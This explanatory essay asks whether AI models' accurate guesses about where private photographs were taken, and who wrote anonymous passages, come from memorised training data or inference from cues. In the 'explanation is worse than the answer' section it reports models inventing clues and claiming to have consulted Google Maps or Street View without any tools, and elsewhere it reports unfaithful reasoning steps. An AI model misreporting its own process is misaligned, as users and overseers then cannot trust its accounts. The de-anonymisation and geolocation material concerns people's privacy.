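# Memory or Inference? Explaining AI Systems' Impressive Guesses from Few Clues

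## What recall, shortcuts and inference each mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and most current ones also accept images. These models can sometimes state a fact that nobody gave them, such as where someone took a private photograph, who wrote an unsigned page, or whether the current conversation is a test. They do this from sparse cues, which are small or indirect pieces of evidence such as soil colour or a turn of phrase. Some people who study these guesses think the model inferred the answer from the cues. Sceptics think the training data contained the material, or that the model responded to a surface feature that happened to correlate with the right answer. Judging between these explanations requires a few definitions and some knowledge of how developers build the models.

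### Training, and what outsiders know of it

Developers start with an enormous collection of text, which they cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers also include images, often with the captions and web pages that surrounded them, so the model can learn to link a view of a place with its name. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes a further stage that produces the newer "reasoning" models. In this stage, the model generates many attempts at questions with checkable answers, and training makes the attempts that ended correctly more likely. After training, only the adjusted numbers remain, so the model contains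 no file of documents that anyone could search for a particular photograph.

The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered a model's training data, so a model cannot have stored a photograph taken after that date. Published cutoffs are only approximate. Anthropic defines its published date as the one through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", so the training data can include later material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions data from as late as July 2026, the month of release. A model's reliable knowledge can also end before the published date. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for its model GPT-OSS-120B, but *LLMLagBench* (2025), which dates models by testing their knowledge of events, found that the model's reliable knowledge ended around September 2023. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes such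 gaps partly to web archives, which contain much material older than the archive's own date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as the only strict limit, provided that nobody gives the model newer information afterwards.

An outsider can rarely check whether a given item was in the training data. The same Anthropic summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, including photographs, but describes the websites its crawler visited only by kind ("math sites", for example). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for transparency. IBM reached 95, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group averaging 36. The overall average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and no developer adequately disclosed how much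 its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Companies tend to regard their choice of data as a trade secret, and California's disclosure law, in force since January 2026, requires only a "high-level summary", according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*.

In principle, the European Union's AI Act requires more. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment from Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries that developers have published under the Act and 46 models that appear to lack one. The lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, so outsiders couldn't look up a particular item.

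### Four routes to one beach

Suppose someone photographs a stretch of sand and dune grass under a grey sky, with no sign or building in view, and a model names the beach. (Users ran similar tests on OpenAI's o3 model in 2025.) The model could have identified the beach in at least four ways.

Recall means producing an answer because training stored it with this item or a near copy of it. For example, the photograph may have been on a travel site, with the place's name beneath it, when the developer collected the data. Or the data may have included other people's photographs of the same spot, in which the outline of the headland matches.

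A third way a model can name the beach is from a mark left by the camera. Suppose one local photographer supplied most of the training pictures of this beach, using a lens that leaves a faint purple fringe along bright edges, and the holidaymaker has the same lens. The fringe then predicts the name, though it has nothing to do with the place. It is a shortcut, a surface feature that goes with the right answer in a particular dataset but is not reliably linked to it elsewhere. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests and fail under harder conditions.

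On the last route, the model reasons from what the scene shows. Coarse pale sand, a certain species of grass and low cloud together suggest one stretch of coast, and only a few beaches there are this wide and face west. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a test of photo location, describes the task similarly, as analysing signs, architecture and vegetation, finding corroborating evidence and combining it into a guess. The model also uses background knowledge, which here means general facts learned in training that serve as premises but do not contain the answer to this item. Inference is combining an item's cues with background knowledge to reach an answer the model had not stored for that item.

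All four routes give the same answer for the original photograph. They come apart when someone changes the question.

| Route | New photograph, same beach | Beach with no photographs in the data | Original photograph, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| This photograph stored | Fails | Fails | Likely to fail as the changes grow |
| Other photographs of the spot stored | Succeeds if the view overlaps | Fails | Fails once the headland is gone or mirrored |
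| Camera artifact | Succeeds only with the same lens | Gives the old beach's name if the lens is the same | Fails without the fringe; survives changes to the scene |
| Sand, plants and weather combined | Succeeds | Right coast, perhaps the wrong bay | Survives mirroring; new plants move the guess |

A new photograph of the same beach does little to show whether a model is matching stored pictures or combining cues, since it should succeed either way. A photograph of a new place is a better test, partly because the model's mistakes are informative too. A model that combines cues should tend to miss by a bay or two, while the wrong guesses of one that matches stored pictures wouldn't necessarily be close.

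The predictions for altered images are the least certain. They depend on a hypothesis that changes to the input disrupt memorized content more than generalized knowledge. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports this hypothesis in its survey of the field. It seems plausible, but a model can still recall a memorized picture after a light crop, and a heavy edit can destroy the cues that inference needs.

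Reading the model's explanation may not settle the matter, because the stated reasoning may not describe what produced the answer. The explanation will probably mention the dune grass, but the model could have named the beach from the headland. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports work on openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

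### From an exact copy to general knowledge

Every inference uses remembered premises. The model had to learn somewhere that this grass grows on that coast, and that a beach of that name exists. For any of these feats, we should therefore ask whether training had stored the answer itself or only the premises.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues came close to testing directly whether a model recalls an answer or infers it. Using two Cohere models and a sample of 5 million training documents, they estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's output on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. For the factual questions, the answer often appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents (55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger). For the mathematical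 questions it almost never did, even when it was present elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions tended to show a method, such as a formula or code for the slope of a line, and a document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others. The mathematics was very simple and the sample was a small part of the training data, so the result does not automatically carry over to photographs. But it does show that having the answer stored and having the premises stored can be different conditions, with different traces in the data.

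These processes are connected, though. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced a model's internal workings and found that the parts used for generalizing appeared to be a subset of those used for memorizing. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first learned facts by rote, attached to an arbitrary token. After further training on half of those facts in ordinary wording, they could answer ordinary questions about the other half.

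It is therefore better to think of a scale. An exact copy of the item with its answer is at one end, followed by near copies, such as the same photograph cropped or one taken a step to the left. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes that a prominent definition of memorization counts only word-for-word reproduction. That definition would leave out near copies, and it is too narrow. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten versions of a passage in training data, then measured how well they could detect the passage's presence from the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.87 for ten versions with a few tokens changed. With about a third of the tokens replaced, it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single exact copy.

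Further along are items with the same content in a different form. For the beach, this means another visitor's photograph of the same spot, with the name attached. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call the textual equivalent a semantic duplicate, which is a training item where learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They could search for these in the training data of one model, Olmo 3, because its developers publish it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter that they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Filtering therefore makes it hard to rule out contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or near copies of them in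 a model's training data.

Their next experiment concerns the middle of the scale, where recall and inference are hardest to tell apart. They gave Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test built on short stories that require several steps of deduction. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It did not rise on a related test of detective puzzles, though this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 was near chance on that test to begin with. Recall of individual answers cannot explain the gain on the unseen half, but what the model learned seems to help only on MuSR. They call this shallow generalization. A model trained on one photographer's pictures of every neighbouring bay might do equally well on the holiday snapshot, but badly on photos from another continent. General knowledge, such as the botany and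 geography that would help with any coast, lies further along the scale.

### The case for retrieval, and the reply

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues the sceptical position in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), where he describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a record exactly as it was stored, whereas a language model builds a likely continuation word by word, mixing patterns from its training text, and can't guarantee to reproduce a document faithfully. With enough training text, this kind of retrieval can look like reasoning. Kambhampati compares it to answering the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested analytical skill the first time anyone asked it, but it now mostly tests whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

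Kambhampati's group tested models on block-stacking problems, then renamed every object and action while keeping the logic the same. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems in the plain version and 1 of 600 in the disguised version, while the renaming does not hinder conventional planning software. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the later o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, solved 587 plain problems and 317 disguised ones. It was clearly less tied to the wording than GPT-4, though they describe the newer training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". Both models are now old. In July 2026 Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the process lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

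Recall cannot cover items that did not exist when the model was trained. If the holidaymaker took the photograph this morning, the model could not have stored a copy. The same is true of a proof that nobody had found, such as the one an OpenAI model produced in May 2026 for the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in geometry.

This reply works against recall as defined above, as long as near copies were also absent from the training data. It is weaker against approximate retrieval, because Kambhampati's account already allows for new combinations of old pieces. He denies that the model dependably applies a general procedure, one that would still work if the names changed or the problem grew. Inference, as used here, requires only that the answer was not stored and that the model reached it by combining cues with background knowledge, however principled that combining was. Someone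 could therefore accept everything Kambhampati says about mechanism and still expect the model to locate a photograph taken this morning. Much of the dispute over whether models "really" reason is about cases that meet this weaker standard but not the stricter one.

### Counting the false alarms

Before explaining an apparent feat, one should check that it is real. This requires the false-alarm rate, which is how often a model reports something when it is not so, and accounts of striking successes often omit it. Suppose a model sometimes remarks that it is being tested, and that 50 of its 1,000 conversations are tests and the other 950 are ordinary use. It makes the remark in 45 of the 50 tests, which sounds impressive. But a model that made the remark in every conversation would catch all 50, and its remarks would give no information about which conversations were tests. If the first model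 also makes the remark in 10% of the ordinary conversations, that adds 95 false reports, and only 45 of its 140 reports are right, or about a third. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, there would be 19 false reports, and about 70% of the total would be right.

The same arithmetic applies to researchers' tools. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model judge which pairs of items were duplicates, and checked its judgments against their own labels. The model wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs but missed 30.4% of one class of CodeForces duplicates, so the researchers treat their contamination figures as lower bounds.

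### What follows for keeping a fact private

The difference between recall and inference matters in practice to a holidaymaker who wants to keep a location private. If the model can name only beaches whose photographs it has stored, the holidaymaker can hide the location by keeping the picture off the internet, or at least by posting it without the beach's name.

If the model infers the location, the holidaymaker loses most of that control. The model may be able to work it out from published research by botanists on where the grass grows and by geologists on the sand. The holidaymaker cannot withdraw that research, and asking a developer to delete the picture from its training data would achieve nothing, because the picture was never there. The only protection left is to withhold the cues, and that requires guessing in advance which details of a picture or a page of prose a model could use.

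## Finding where a photograph was taken

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, a photograph of a beach. The picture showed little more than sand, surf, sparse dune plants and a kite under a grey sky, but o3 correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Its explanation was that the sand matched many Californian state beaches and that the state's winter cloud often looks like that. Those clues might have been enough to identify California, but not to pick that beach over its neighbours.

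At first, sceptics suspected something cruder than recall. The file might have contained hidden location data, or o3 might have remembered from earlier conversations where Piper lived, or traced her internet address. The blogger Scott Alexander set out to exclude these possibilities in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. (GeoGuessr is an online game in which players see a picture from Street View, Google's collection of street-level photographs, and guess where it belongs on a map.)

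### Alexander's six pictures

Alexander used one Street View image and five of his own old photographs, none of which were available online. He pasted a screenshot of each into a drawing program and saved it again, which removed the metadata (the time, camera details and sometimes location that a camera stores in the file). He also mirrored every picture to make it harder to match against Street View. Only one picture was taken within a thousand miles of where he was, so his internet address could not have helped much.

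| Picture | True location | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain (Street View) | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, the Llano Estacado; its exact point was about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Trail above Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| Student's dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | A large public university, with Ohio State as an example |
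| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest, then England, then Wisconsin |
| Close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges; the Mekong came fourth |
| House with the same lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander counted the Nepal answer as exactly right. The answer for the plain was less precise than it sounds, because the Llano Estacado covers roughly 300 by 100 miles. For the dorm room, o3 got the place wrong but dated the picture to between 2000 and 2007. Alexander had taken it around 2005.

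o3 had ranked the Mekong, the correct river, fourth because upstream dams now trap its silt and have turned the lower river from brown towards blue-green. But the photograph dated from 2008. When Alexander started a new conversation and supplied the year, o3 moved the Mekong to first place, although it chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, more than a thousand miles from the correct one. This is the change to expect if o3 was reasoning about silt, since a date would not make a stored copy of the picture a better match. However, this was a single trial, and Alexander could not prove that o3 carried nothing over from the first conversation.

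The house stood on an ordinary suburban street of the kind Street View covers thoroughly, so o3 may well have had pictures of that street in its training data. It still wrongly chose Minnesota. Alexander looked up the street o3 named and found the resemblance to his old neighbourhood uncanny.

Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* describes how Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, tested o3's reliance on metadata by giving it images with false GPS coordinates and reminding it to read them. o3 flagged that coordinates in suburban Bangkok could not belong to an Andean coffee landscape, so it could at least locate a scene without relying on the file's coordinates. Patterson also played five rounds against o3 and narrowly lost on points, despite guessing closer in three. Alexander thought this contest was too easy to mean much, since about half the pictures contained a legible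 place name.

### A new photograph is not a new place

The cruder explanations are mostly ruled out, but a sceptic can still point to the training data. Street View frames are public, and popular places appear in huge numbers of public photographs, usually with the name attached. Because Alexander's pictures were private, the model could not have stored copies of them, but it may have stored other views of the same places. The trail above Gorak Shep, for example, is on the way to Everest Base Camp, and hikers have long posted pictures of it online. Mirroring the picture does little to rule out memory in this case, since a heap of rocks looks much the same when flipped.

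Nearly all the tests so far also fail to rule out that the system is relying on stored views of the place. They use new photographs of old places, which are much easier to get than photographs of new places.

Readers who repeated the experiment found a pattern that fits the sceptic's view. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* collects their results. The most thorough reader, who went by Disordered Fermion, gave o3 ten photographs with the metadata removed. Four answers were right or within about 3 km: a valley in Jerusalem, a resort in Costa Rica, a state park in Maryland and an old car factory in Detroit (o3 named a different old car factory nearby). For two of these, o3 gave a specific location only after a follow-up question. The other six answers were off by between 230 and 10,500 km. o3 placed a photograph from central Illinois in Japan and one from Buffalo,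 New York, in South Wales. Fermion concluded that o3 did best on tourist destinations, where people take a lot of pictures.

Failures reported by other readers fit this. One reader gave o3 unpublished photographs of Siberian streets and found that its guesses were often thousands of kilometres out, even when it correctly identified the country as Russia. For another reader, o3 placed a mountain scene from Kyrgyzstan in Colorado. Alexander then tried two more of his own mountain pictures. o3 recognised the upper slopes of Mount Fuji from a vague close-up. It mistook a close-up from Mount Olympus for a limestone trail in the American Midwest, and when Alexander supplied the full photograph, it guessed Mont Ventoux in France and listed Olympus third.

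Stored views would produce exactly this advantage for tourist spots. Inference would produce some of it too, because people write more about famous places and the model knows more about them as a result. The misses are a little more informative. Some in Fermion's test were near misses that combining cues should produce, such as when o3 mistook a summit in West Virginia for one in Virginia 280 km away. o3 also placed an Illinois photo in Japan, which is harder to explain. Either the photo had almost no usable cues or o3 put far too much weight on a misleading one.

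A reader called Rappatoni suggested a more mundane explanation for o3's guess about the Nepal picture, one that did not involve stored views. Rappatoni argued that most people, if asked where on the Tibetan Plateau someone might plant a flag and photograph it, would say Everest, and that Base Camp is only about 3 km from Gorak Shep. Alexander replied that o3 had reasoned about the trail, not the camp, but conceded that its coordinates were closer to the camp than to the true spot. Even if Rappatoni is right, o3 would still have inferred the answer by combining the flag and path with background knowledge about where trekkers go. But the rocks would have helped much less than the story suggests, perhaps only by hinting that these were the Himalayas.

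The computer scientist Daniel Kang argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on GeoGuessr-style tasks, because their answers are hard to find and easy to check. If so, the feat is weaker evidence of general intelligence. But o3 could still be inferring locations rather than recalling them, since practice on a million places could teach it how to read road markings as well as what particular roads look like. Alexander pointed out that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had probably had less of this training, scored nearly as well on one public benchmark. James Hays, who has worked on locating photographs by computer since 2008, similarly described such models as "surprisingly good at geolocation right out of the box" in an article from Georgia Tech (2026). Hays cannot inspect the companies' training data either, so this is an informed impression.

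### Tests on private material

Anecdotes don't show how many attempts were made in total. To measure how often a model succeeds, someone has to choose a set of photographs in advance and report the result for every one. The photographs should be unpublished, to rule out the possibility that the model has stored copies of them.

Bellingcat, an investigative group that often has to establish where a picture was taken, tested AI models on 25 of its staff's own holiday photographs, from every continent. It ran 500 trials in June 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two months later it repeated the test with newer models, as described in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, and left out five of the photographs because they had appeared in its first article. This was the right decision, since a published photograph can enter the next model's training data and a search tool can find it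 immediately. Researchers therefore use up their private test photographs when they illustrate reports with them.

One of the remaining pictures showed a hotel on the shore at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models identified the country but guessed Scheveningen, a better-known Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier. They seem to have picked the most famous place that fit the picture, and a person reasoning from a Ferris wheel and a North Sea beach might make the same mistake. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro chose France. Only Google's AI Mode named Noordwijk, and it also had the best overall score. But AI Mode is a search product, and if it consulted web pages while answering, its success is weak evidence of what the underlying model had stored or could infer.

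*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* (Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on unpublished photographs taken by the researchers and people they knew, mostly in Europe, with a few from Mexico. When simply asked for the location, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the exact position for 66% of the photographs, came within 50 km for 78% and named the right country for 93%. The researchers counted an answer as exact if it gave either the correct city or the precise place.

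The researchers say the set has 100 photographs, but their percentages suggest it has 41. The three figures for Gemini 3 Pro correspond to 27, 32 and 38 out of 41. Of the 108 percentages in the results, 105 match a whole number out of 41 after rounding, and the other three are all 58%, close to 24 out of 41 (58.5%). The researchers mention removing a substantial number of photographs that showed personal details, which may explain the difference. With 41 photographs, a 95% interval around the 66% would run from about 51% to 78%, compared with about 56% to 75% for 100, and a difference of two or three points between models or prompts would amount to a single photograph.

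The examples that Di Gisi and colleagues describe show that a model can reach a correct answer in different ways. In a street scene from Copenhagen, the bus-stop display gave the street name, so the model mainly needed to read it. For a picture from the Mexican island of Holbox, the model's explanation apparently described some wooden posts as often photographed at that spot, which sounds as if it was recalling stored views. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a Sicilian harbour on the Mediterranean but combined the cues badly. It cited palm trees, a flat-roofed building and the arrangement of the boats, and chose Lebanon under one prompt and Crete under another.

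The largest private set belongs to the IMAGEO-Bench benchmark. In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on this set and on two public ones, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison of public and private photographs. The private set has 220 photographs according to their description, but 270 according to their breakdown by type. These are the results for two of the stronger models.

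| Photographs | o3: right city | o3: median error | Gemini 2.5 Pro: right city | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private collection | 60.8% | 0.9 km | 58.7% | 0.7 km |
| Public street scenes, 123 countries | 42.0% | 8.2 km | 44.1% | 4.2 km |
| Public pictures of US businesses and sights | 23.9% | 214.3 km | 26.4% | 150.4 km |

All ten models named the city more often for the private photographs than for either public set. If they had been relying mainly on stored copies of public pictures, we would expect the opposite. But the sets are so different that we can't conclude much from this. The private photographs were probably easier, since even a small model, Llama 3.2 11B, named the country for 89% of them and only 67% of the public street scenes.

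A proper comparison would give the same model two photographs of each place, one long public and one new, with similar views and the same cues. Neither Li and colleagues nor Di Gisi and colleagues did this. A model that depends on stored copies should do worse on the new photograph in each pair, which the rival explanation, inference from cues, would not predict. The comparison still would not test whether the model remembers the view from other photographs, since the place itself would not be new.

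Li and colleagues found one pattern that seems hard to explain by recall. On the American pictures, the models' longitude guesses clustered in the middle of the country regardless of where the picture was taken, and their latitude guesses did so less. The researchers attribute this to vegetation, climate and the angle of the sun, which all change from north to south, while fewer visible things change from east to west. A model that had stored the place would get both coordinates right. The results are close to what we would expect from a model that used plants and light to estimate latitude roughly and, with less evidence about longitude, guessed near the middle.

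### Street View habits and remembered captions

Apart from the problem of stored copies, tests on Street View images allow shortcuts that are useless for a holiday snapshot. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three top GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, wrote down how they located 500 Street View scenes. They cited poles, plants and buildings, but also these shortcuts: the Street View car, the quality of its camera and which areas Google had covered.

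A model that had seen enough Street View in training could have learned the same tricks, so a high score in GeoGuessr may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* uses pictures from five of the game's maps, one of which contains users' own photographs instead of Street View frames. A model that relies on clues from Google's camera should do worse on that map than its other scores would suggest. Holiday photographs don't have this problem, which is another reason to give the private tests more weight than their small size alone would justify.

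A model that had learned captions along with pictures could also seem to recognise a landscape while really remembering its caption. Many of the Flickr photographs in the public collection YFCC100M, for example, have captions that name the place. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* using probes. A probe is a simple predictor trained on a model's internal activity to test whether certain information, here latitude and longitude, can be read from it. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in location that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

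Models trained on pictures together with text did much better than models trained on pictures alone. The best of them reached an R² of about 0.8 on street scenes, while most of the picture-only models averaged below 0.3. To test whether remembered captions were responsible, the researchers took a sample of about 200,000 photographs, dropped the 17,634 whose captions named a country and the 17 with coordinates, and retrained the probes. R² fell by at most 0.025 for any model and type of picture, and for street scenes it rose slightly.

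This is decent but narrow evidence that exact memory of such captions does not explain the gap. The researchers removed the pictures from the probes' data but could not remove them from the models' training data. They filtered out countries and coordinates, so a caption that said only "Eiffel Tower" or "Lisbon" would have stayed in. The check also concerns what can be read from the insides of fairly small open models, which is quite different from o3 naming a beach.

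### When the explanation is worse than the answer

Talreja and colleagues collected the players' accounts to compare them with the models' own. The best models named the correct country almost as often as the experts did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 91% of the scenes, and the three players for 90%, 97% and 97%. The gap was wider for the explanations. The researchers had a language model compare each step of an explanation with an expert's account and give a combined score out of 100. Experts scored about 57 against one another, since they often picked different clues, and the highest-scoring model, GPT-4.1, scored about 44.

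Some of the models' mistakes were ordinary overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post as the standard German design when the road was in Czechia. Others were inventions, such as signs in a particular language that the picture did not contain. Several models reported checking Google Maps, Google Earth or Street View, although the researchers had given them no tools at all. (Di Gisi and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro checking its clues against maps and Street View in the Copenhagen example. Their account of the experiment mentions no such tools, so this was quite possibly the same kind of fiction.)

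A bad explanation doesn't show that the model already knew the answer and made up the rest. As a baseline, Talreja and colleagues gave a language model the name of the place without the picture and had it write a plausible list of clues, which scored 18. Llama 3.2 11B, one of the weaker models, did see the pictures, but its explanations scored 24, hardly better. Yet it named the right country 58% of the time, which nobody could do across a worldwide set without getting a good deal of information from the images. Most of that information was missing from its explanations.

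The missing part could equally have been a stored view or thousands of small associations, impossible for the model to put into words, between places and the look of their verges. Trevor Rainbolt, a well-known GeoGuessr player, has similarly said he could never explain one of his near-impossible guesses, and nobody concludes that he had memorised the photograph. A poor explanation is about as likely whether the model remembered the place or inferred it, so it gives little reason to prefer either account. A fluent explanation of the sand and the surf doesn't prove inference either if, as in the baseline, a model can write a reasonable list of clues from the name alone.

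### The famous prompt, and newer models

Piper had used a long prompt that told o3 to list its observations first, consider several locations and argue against its leading guess. She had developed it by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided the error. Alexander used the same prompt and thought Patterson might have found o3 less impressive because Patterson hadn't used it. The first proper comparison came a year later in Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, which tested o3 on 200 public photographs, mostly of roads and landscapes, with both the long prompt and a plain one.

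The plain prompt did slightly better than the long one. Its median error was 83 km, compared with 102 km for the long prompt, and it placed 109 pictures within 100 km, compared with 99. The two were almost equal within 25 km, with 58 pictures for the plain prompt and 59 for the long one. The skill therefore came from the model, and a user needs no special technique to get it.

Commenters objected that o3 might have seen these pictures in training. Goedecke replied that o3 would have done better if it had. This seems mostly right. All 200 photographs came from public collections, but o3 missed half of them by more than 83 km. If it could recall a photograph with its location, its error should have been close to zero. Some of the 58 near hits may have been recalled, but recall cannot explain most of the answers that were only roughly right. Evidently, a model cannot always retrieve a photograph's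 location just because the photograph is in a public collection.

Goedecke also tried two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and both did worse than o3, with median errors of about 160 km. Bellingcat similarly found in 2025 that GPT-5 was less accurate than the older o4-mini-high. So better general reasoning does not automatically make a model better at locating photographs. Something more specific in the training of o3 and o4-mini must have helped, perhaps a larger share of geographical images or the practice that Kang suspected. Either could have supplied stored views or useful background knowledge.

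Other companies' models have moved the other way. In September 2026 Anthropic described its models as approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* compares Claude models with human GeoGuessr players on 6,000 photographs, with the human figures taken from a 2024 study. This large sample is good for measuring progress between models but poor for separating inference from recall, because the photographs come from the same Flickr collection that Locatelli and colleagues worried about. That collection is older than any of these models and freely available to anyone assembling training data. Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested Anthropic's claim for Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* and found big improvements, but they still regarded human investigators as essential.

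### Country, region and exact spot

The case for inference is strong at the country level. Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the country for 93% of Di Gisi and colleagues' private photographs, and o3 did so for 97% of the private set in IMAGEO-Bench, where no copy of the picture could have been in the training data. A model can often identify a country from the language on signs, road markings and the side of the road people drive on, without having stored a view of the particular place. Li and colleagues counted the words in o3's explanations and found that signs, streets and traffic dominated, while plants and terrain came up much less. Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online* describes three chatbots that recognised Russia even from a Street View image of a nearly empty road, with only trees and road markings as clues, though none could be more precise.

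These percentages probably overstate the models' ability. Researchers' own photographs tend to come from the countries where they live and go on holiday, and if many of the photographs in a set come from one country, a model can score well by naming that country as its default guess. Even Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models that Di Gisi and colleagues tested, identified the country correctly 76% of the time. Models also perform worse on places outside Europe and North America. On the street-level questions in *Where on Earth?*, models scored up to 42.7% higher on pictures from YouTube, which mainly showed European and American places, than on pictures from the Chinese site Bilibili.

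For regions, the evidence is thinner but still favours inference, largely because of the mistakes the models make. They placed the Texan plain 110 miles away on the same plateau, mistook the Michigan suburb for a similar one in Minnesota, and paired the right latitude with a vague longitude. One would expect these errors from a model inferring a location from visible clues, not from one recalling stored copies. Fermion's larger errors show that this inference doesn't always work, so the ability shouldn't be judged by its best examples.

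Recall is hardest to rule out when a system identifies the exact spot, as it does in the famous stories. Some exact answers are easy to explain because the picture contains a street name or a shop sign. One reader watched o3 work for more than five minutes on a partly hidden shop name in a French town square, and after a quarter of an hour it had found the right place. That was plainly inference, possibly with help from a web search. Many of the other exact hits are at places that visitors photograph constantly, where a new picture may closely resemble hundreds of old ones. None of these studies used only places that nobody had photographed before, such as a newly built street or a private garden. In the trials by Alexander and his readers, o3 mostly failed to locate ordinary places with no legible text, like the Michigan house and the Siberian streets. Piper's beach, which o3 apparently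 identified from sand, surf and sky, is a public state beach that people in Monterey can easily visit and photograph.

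## Naming the writer of an anonymous text

Kelsey Piper, whose beach o3 had located in 2025, also tests new models by pasting in passages she has never published and asking who wrote them. Earlier models generally gave wrong answers that she found flattering, according to her post quoted in SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified her. Piper described five of her tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*.

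| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a column about a Ukrainian television series (125 words) | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

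The column is the least surprising of these, since Piper writes political columns for a living. She had never published a film review or any fantasy. She wrote the college essay when, by her own account, her prose was much worse, though she concedes that its subject, competitive debating, may have helped identify her.

Columnist Megan McArdle then repeated the test for The Washington Post's opinion section. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her results. Claude named her from 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier, and from 1,132 words of a science fiction novel begun just before the pandemic. It needed as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, even after she had removed the most specific biographical details. These word counts are minimums, since McArdle kept trying shorter passages to see how few words Claude needed, and the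 excerpt doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

### A new passage by a familiar writer

Claude could not have matched McArdle's chapters to a stored copy if they had never left her computer. Piper's drafts are slightly weaker evidence, because she gives such passages to every new model, and an earlier conversation could in principle have entered a later model's training data. She has now published several of them, so those can't be used to test future models, and the same is true of Bellingcat's published photographs. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Semafor's Tom Chivers also replicated the finding, but he used a passage from a book he had published in 2019, which a model could have stored.

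However, testing a model on unpublished text does not rule out a stored profile of the writer. Piper has published a lot online under her own name, and a model trained on that writing could learn how she builds sentences, what comparisons she makes and which subjects she returns to. This could happen without anyone at Anthropic intending it. *Truesight*, which proposes a benchmark for such guesses, points out that knowing who is writing makes it much easier to predict the next word, which is what a language model learns to do.

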